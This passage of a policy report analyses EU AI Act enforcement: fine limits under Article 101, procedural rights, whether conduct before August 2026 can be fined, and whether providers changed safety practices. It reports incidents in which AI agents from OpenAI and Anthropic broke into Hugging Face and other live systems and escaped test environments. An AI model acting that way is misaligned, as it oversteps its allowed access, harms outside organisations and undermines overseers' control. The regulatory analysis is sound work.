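- fails to comply with a request for information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for companies that fail to provide information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds for a fine.

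The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03). Below that, the fixed amount applies:

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |
| €300 billion | €9 billion | €9 billion | 3% |

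A small provider could thus lose more than a third of a year's revenue. Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, applies whichever limit is lower for small companies, but Article 101 has no such rule. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion, a figure that assumes the whole group's turnover counts. Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a large group might argue that only the turnover of the subsidiary providing the model should count. For comparison, the maximum is 4% of turnover under the EU's privacy law and 6% under the Digital Services Act.

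The amount of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and it must be proportionate and dissuasive. Article 101 also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", usually a sum charged for each day until a company complies. But the article does not give the Commission the power to impose one, so a company that kept refusing access to a model would not automatically owe more each day.

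The Commission must take a provider's commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets a fine. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) interprets this to mean that it may reduce a fine for commitments a company has "implemented", depending on the circumstances. A company that signs the Code and then ignores it should therefore not expect a lower fine. A company that opts out of a chapter also loses the benefit of the Code for the duties in that chapter, so xAI, which opted out of the copyright chapter, presumably could not use the Code to reduce a fine over copyright.

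The European Commission cannot fine a company just for breaking the Code. In its questions and answers on the Code, the Commission describes it as guidance that imposes no obligations, so it would have to show that the company had also broken the Act. But if Larch had promised to report thefts of its model within five days and took two months, it would have trouble arguing that it had reported "without undue delay".

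### The provider's defence

The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to send a written reply of no more than 50 pages, plus evidence. The Commission can ignore a late reply. The procedural rules do not mention an oral hearing.

Once it has the findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives every document mentioned in the findings, with trade secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider can normally read the other documents without redactions, but must not share them with the provider. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and it does not disclose its own internal documents or those of the scientific panel.

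These rights could discourage some outsiders from helping the AI Office. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a case agrees that the accused company may get access to them under these rules. A security researcher could ask the Commission to remove confidential details from the company's copy, but the company's outside experts might still see those details.

The EU's Court of Justice can reassess a fine for itself and cancel, reduce or increase it, so a company that appeals risks a larger fine.

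### Fines for conduct before 2 August 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's duties under Article 55 already applied but the Commission's power to fine under Article 101 did not. The Act has no specific rule on whether the Commission can now fine a company for what it did in the year before Article 101 applied.

The Commission could argue that it can fine companies for conduct before August 2026. Companies have known about the duties and the fines since 2024, and the procedural rules allow a fine within five years of the conduct, with no exception for conduct before that date.

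The argument against fining providers for breaches that ended before 2 August 2026 is stronger. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and the EU's courts have extended this principle to competition fines. In July 2026 no fine applied. In its guidelines, the Commission also promised to fine providers who were "not fully compliant on that date", meaning 2 August 2026, which suggests it had ongoing breaches in mind.

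OpenAI and Anthropic might also cite the Commission's assurance that it would not reproach signatories for failing to implement the Code fully right after signing. That would be a weak defence for an incident almost a year after the Code came out, and the assurance applied only to the first year.

A breach that began in the first year and continued past 2 August is different, because the company was still breaking the Act when fines became available. The Commission would therefore have to separate what ended in July from what did not:

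| Possible breach | Timing | Whether a fine seems possible |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent the July break-ins | Over before 2 August | Probably not |
| Poor assessment of the risks of internal tests | Began before 2 August and may have continued | Yes, for any period after 2 August |
| Late report on Hugging Face | OpenAI informed the Commission in July, but the date of its formal report is not public | Only if the report was still overdue on 2 August |
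| Late report on the wiki | OpenAI's leadership knew for weeks before 5 September | Yes, for any delay after 2 August, if OpenAI had to report the incident |
| Incorrect answer to a request for information | After 24 August | Yes |

Even when fining a company for a continuing breach, the Commission should probably count only the days since 2 August 2026, when its powers began. If a company should have reported an incident on 10 June 2026 but did so on 20 October, the report was 132 days late, but only 79 of those days fall after 2 August. The five-year time limit would start on 20 October, when the breach ended.

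Anthropic seems to have a better case than OpenAI that its breach, if there was one, ended by 2 August. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic halted all its cyberattack tests on 23 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. But stopping the tests does not prove that it had corrected its risk assessment by 2 August. Faisal also reports that OpenAI disclosed on 1 October that it had warned over 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems. If any of that access happened after 2 August, the Commission would not need to rely on the events in July.

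The Commission would also have to prove intent or negligence. According to Faisal, Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner for leaving the models connected to the internet. A mistake can still be negligent, and checking for an internet connection before a cyberattack test seems like a basic precaution.

The companies may have another defence, because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In its guidelines, the Commission applies that deadline to a model's whole lifecycle, including later versions from the same pre-training run. If GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, came from the same run as one of those earlier models, its provider could argue that Article 55 did not yet apply to it. The AI Office would need the training records to check this.

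### The first cases

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen, who cites AFP. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with specific incidents. The Commission already had the power Regnier described, and he did not name a model that it planned to recall.

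Formal proceedings now look more likely than a recall. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open proceedings that month, although the decision might slip to January. Stanciuc, writing on 6 December, reported no later developments.

Opening proceedings would mean the Commission was considering a fine, not that it had found a breach. It can close a case if it finds no grounds for a fine. The rules set no deadline for a decision.

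Judging by enforcement of the Digital Services Act, a fine could take years. The Act's rules for the largest platforms applied from August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, that December and fined it €120 million in December 2025. At the same pace, a fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would come around the end of 2028.

Either company could offer commitments long before then. The Commission might well accept them, because if it fined the company, it would probably have to defend in court its view that the Act's research exemption does not protect a company whose model escapes from a test.

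## Whether providers changed their behaviour before fines were available

From 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026, providers had duties under the AI Act, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches. If companies improved their safety practices that year because they had to report to the AI Office, reporting would seem to work even without penalties. There is little public evidence of this. The clearest change with a known date is a document about training data, which OpenAI dated three days before fines became available.

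### What would count as evidence

Good evidence would show a dated change in practice, link it to something the AI Office asked or the company had to file, and rule out better explanations. Suppose a company started testing its models for harmful manipulation in February 2026, a month after the AI Office asked why it had no such test, and neither its customers nor any other law called for one. The new testing would be hard to explain without the AI Office. If the company had only written a new policy describing tests it already ran, its models would be no safer.

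The prospect of fines makes the first year harder to interpret. A company that complied in late July 2026, before fines were available, knew they were coming and might not have complied otherwise.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office spent the first year questioning providers informally. According to the European Commission, it held these technical compliance dialogues to improve how providers assess and mitigate systemic risks, and most of the relevant providers are implementing the Code. The Commission doesn't give an example of a practice that improved, so its account doesn't show whether the dialogues led to better practices. It may have examples that it can't publish, because it must protect companies' confidential information.

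Mätzler found the supervision very cooperative, but officials were less satisfied with the providers. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. This is a bad sign, because systemic-risk models generally come from the larger providers. However, the official specifically mentioned the summary of training data, so the companies may have been more open about safety.

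The AI Office seems to have got what it wanted from only some companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the Commission had written to developers who had not replied to informal questions about copyright. She also said that close dialogue with other developers had made formal questions on safety unnecessary.

### The training-data summaries

Article 53 requires every provider to publish a summary of the content used to train a model. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the summary is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. The summary matters more for copyright than for safety, but because it is public, outsiders can check whether and roughly when a company complied, which they can't do with a Model Report.

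OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, just after the duty began, without such a summary. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter* was covering concerns about this by mid-September. In December, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by the advocacy group Open Future, complained that Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models had also appeared without meaningful summaries. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data in the documents released with the models. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press in March 2026, still found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

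OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, 231 days later.

The approaching fines best explain that date. OpenAI filled in the AI Office's template, which it would have had no reason to use without the AI Act. Public complaints in September, December and March had not produced a summary, and the July break-ins were unrelated to training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that many additional providers had also submitted summaries as enforcement began.

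The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, also grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. It scores each section of the template using a method published in a peer-reviewed paper. The table shows some results from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a later and longer list.

| Provider | Signed the Code | Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Other models with no summary found |
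|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Yes | Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ | 0 |
| Google | Yes | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | Yes | GPT-5.2 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Mistral | Yes | Mistral Large 3 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Grok 4.5 | C | C | 0 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | No | Muse Spark | C | D+ | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Signing the Code made no obvious difference among the large companies. Meta, which didn't sign, got the same grades as Anthropic, which did, and the lab found no Meta model without a summary.

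OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 shows what a D+ for usefulness means. Under the template, providers are supposed to list the most relevant domain names from which they collected data. OpenAI instead lists categories, such as patent repositories and community sites, and names no domains. A newspaper could not tell from the summary whether OpenAI had trained the model on its articles.

Large companies have a reason to be vague about their sources, because a detailed list could help authors and publishers sue them. Lawsuits probably made these companies less forthcoming, although they can encourage better behaviour in other cases.

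The lab found 39 summaries and 20 missing ones in early August, and 80 summaries and 46 missing ones in the later count. The share of models with a summary fell slightly, from 66% to 63%. Both counts are preliminary, and the later search was longer, so it would be expected to find more models both with and without summaries. The later count also includes old Microsoft models such as Phi-2, from 2023, which do not need a summary until August 2027. Still, the threat of fines seems to have led companies to publish summaries for many of their main models, though not to comply fully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the Hugging Face break-in, is among the models still without a summary.

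The lab's lists of models with and without summaries both omit GPT-5, the subject of the original complaint. This may be because GPT-5 came from the same pre-training run as a model released before August 2025. In that case OpenAI has until August 2027 to publish a summary, and the complaint was premature. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", so it could not claim the later deadline for that model.

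### Frameworks written or revised to fit the Code

A Framework is only weak evidence that the Code changed a company's practice, because several companies had similar policies before the Code existed. Anthropic published its first in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. The Code's drafters probably borrowed from these policies, which would explain some of the similarity between the Code and the Frameworks.

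OpenAI links its Frontier Governance Framework to the Code. But the document builds on OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI may have explained how its existing practices align with the Code without changing them. OpenAI also has a form for complaints about its compliance with the Code's copyright chapter. It is very unlikely that OpenAI would have created this form without the Code, though the form does not make a model safer.

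New frameworks could well be a response to California's SB 53 rather than to the Code. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish documents on how they manage catastrophic risk. One way to separate the two influences is to check whether a framework sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation. The Code requires signatories to set these tiers, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention harmful manipulation.

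At least one provider changed its safety policy before fines were available. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation, about two months after the Commission published the Code, which Google signed. This is the best public candidate for a safety policy change caused by the EU, but Google DeepMind linked the addition to its own research on manipulation and may have planned it anyway. There is no public record of the AI Office asking for it, and the office could not have fined Google for leaving it out.

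### What the companies volunteered

Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew. This is some of the best evidence for informal dialogue because the AI Office had no power to demand the information at the time.

But OpenAI had other reasons to speak up. It also briefed the Trump administration before its announcement, according to an anonymous source cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The US government had recently restricted the technology of both companies, so they had good reason to keep governments informed whatever the AI Act required. OpenAI also could not have kept the break-in quiet for long. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, points out that Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement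 before either side knew who was behind it.

OpenAI's formal incident report on Hugging Face is more closely tied to the EU than the briefing, because Article 55 requires such reports. The report suggests the duty had some effect even in the first year. But the filing date is not public, so OpenAI may have filed it after 2 August.

Incidents known only to the provider would be a better test. OpenAI's agents used the German-language wiki and RubyGems in the spring of 2026, during the first year. There is no public sign that OpenAI told the AI Office about either incident before August. OpenAI may not have known about them by then, since Reuters found only that its leadership had learned of the wiki incident some weeks before 5 September.

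If those weeks fell in August, OpenAI stayed silent in public after fines became available. It had also not filed a formal report on RubyGems by 18 September, although it probably did not have to. So the possibility of a fine did not lead to quick disclosure either, at least in the first few weeks.

### Changes after 2 August 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI named its models as the cause of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, and the Commission gained its powers on 2 August. Because these events happened within 13 days, a simple comparison of safety practices before and after August cannot separate the effect of the powers from that of the incidents, though the order of events helps a little.

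| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic halted its cyberattack tests | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July |
| 5 September | OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misalignment | Researchers published their findings on the wiki on 4 September |
| 16 September | OpenAI published the framework and disclosed more cases | The Commission's warning on 7 September and the RubyGems findings on 11 September |
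| 9 October | Anthropic published a review and announced that it had suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | The first formal requests in August, and more questions by early October |

OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment looks more like a response to researchers and journalists than to the Commission. OpenAI promised it a day after the researchers published and two days before the Commission publicly warned about the quality of incident reports. The framework also covers unexpected model behaviour even when nobody is harmed, and the EU does not clearly require reports on such cases. Compliance therefore does not fully explain the framework, though OpenAI may have hoped to prevent stricter rules.

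The Commission could still have influenced the details. A spokesperson told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI and other leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models, but this does not show who proposed them. Euractiv also reported that current and former employees of AI companies had issued public warnings, and that the leaders of the main developers had agreed, the weekend before OpenAI published its framework, to do more on safety. Anthropic's chief executive had called for that coordination.

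OpenAI has since disclosed many more cases, and had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Those months were part of the first year, when the AI Office was relying on dialogue. Either OpenAI knew about the cases then and did not tell the public, or its monitoring was too poor to detect them. It might have told the AI Office privately, but the Commission later asked how many incidents had happened, which suggests that the office did not have a full list.

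Anthropic's decision in October to suspend live internet access for all internal evaluations is easier to connect to the EU. Anthropic reported the suspension in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. The AI Office's August questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. If Anthropic received those questions, it had a strong reason to examine its own test environments.

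But the review contains a simpler explanation. Anthropic had found its models misusing live websites, and cutting off their internet access was an obvious response. It had already halted its cyberattack tests in July, before the Commission could send formal requests. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which must have worried an American company at least as much as a request from the Commission.

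dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's questions to both companies on 9 October, the same day as the review. That looks like a link but probably isn't one, because a review of this size takes longer than a few days. At most, the questions may have affected when Anthropic published it or how much it included.

### Other pressures on the companies

Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into, pushed for changes before the Commission publicly did. On 25 July its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He had met OpenAI's executives and asked for $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence, and for the details of the attack so that others could study it. Eleven days later, two OpenAI staff members described the incident at the Black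 Hat security conference. The AI Act does not require conference talks, so Delangue's demand and the security industry's habit of discussing attacks in public explain this one better than the Act does.

*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions that OpenAI also faces a lawsuit over the break-in. A lawsuit gives a company a reason to isolate its tests better, but also to write less about what went wrong. The lawsuit is therefore a more plausible cause of new safeguards than of OpenAI's long series of disclosures.

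Customers probably influenced providers' documents more than their testing. OpenAI's page on the AI Act is partly a guide for businesses that have their own duties under the Act and need information about the models they use. A bank that builds a product on GPT-5.2 may well refuse to sign a contract until it gets that information. This pressure comes indirectly from the Act, but it would exist even if the AI Office never questioned OpenAI.

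### Whether dialogue works without penalties

The main argument for informal dialogue is that people speak more freely to a regulator who cannot punish them. If an engineer tells the AI Office that a test is unreliable, the office can help the company find a better one. Once a wrong answer can lead to a fine of 3% of turnover, the company will want its lawyers to check every sentence. Wei and Heim's findings on incident reporting in other industries support this argument.

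The early notice in July and OpenAI's offer in May to give the AI Office access to its models both fit this argument. Virkkunen's remark about close dialogue also suggests that some companies told the office enough about safety to satisfy it.

The first year was a poor test of dialogue without penalties, because the AI Office would soon be able to fine companies for any breach that continued. In May, during the dispute over access to Mythos, the Commission publicly reminded Anthropic of these coming powers, IAPP reported. A company that cooperated may have done so freely, or because it wanted a good relationship with its future enforcer.

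The argument for penalties is that a company free to choose what it shares will share what makes it look good or what is about to come out anyway. Events in the first year support this a fair amount. Larger providers hesitated to share information, some companies ignored informal questions, and OpenAI published its summary for GPT-5.2 more than seven months late. According to Euronews, the AI Office also found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents were insufficient.

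Küsters makes a similar point about the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks OpenAI and Hugging Face deserve recognition for disclosing what they did, but calls their willingness "a weak foundation for a security regime". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance objects that "self-reporting by the party at fault is not verification". That is true, but it also applies to reports made under threat of a fine, because a fine raises the penalty for a false answer but does not help the AI Office identify one.

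On balance, the training-data summaries support the case for penalties. The incidents do not clearly support either side, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave early notice of some before fines were available, but OpenAI was slow to disclose others once they were.

Dialogue probably works better on subjects that a company loses little by discussing, such as how to test whether a model could escape human control, which both the company and the AI Office want to know. A company has much more to lose from naming the websites it took data from or admitting to an incident nobody else has noticed, so dialogue alone is least likely to work on subjects like these.

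Christoph argues that the AI Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will shape whether providers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. Those choices will also affect the informal dialogues. If a company that ignored the Office's questions for a year receives only another letter, other companies will have less reason to answer such questions.

### What confidentiality hides

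The AI Office may have much better evidence than the public of whether providers changed their behaviour. Suppose it asked a company in November 2025 why no outside evaluator had tested a model, and the company's next Model Report included an outside test. The office would have its dated question and both dated reports. The public would see at most a summary of the new report, which would not show that the office had asked about outside testing. The office could also check change logs to see whether companies revised their Frameworks after a dialogue.

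Confidentiality could just as easily hide failures. For example, a company might have loosened a risk tier in spring 2026 over the AI Office's objections without anyone outside the company and the Office knowing.

The public record is probably biased towards failure, though. Journalists and researchers write about break-ins and missing documents, but not about a test that a company quietly added after a phone call. The lack of public success stories is therefore only weak evidence that the dialogues failed.

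The Commission could publish figures that don't reveal any company's secrets, such as how many providers added an outside evaluation, changed a risk tier or delayed a release after a technical compliance dialogue. With only 5 to 15 companies involved, it would have to group some figures so that readers could not work out which company had done what.
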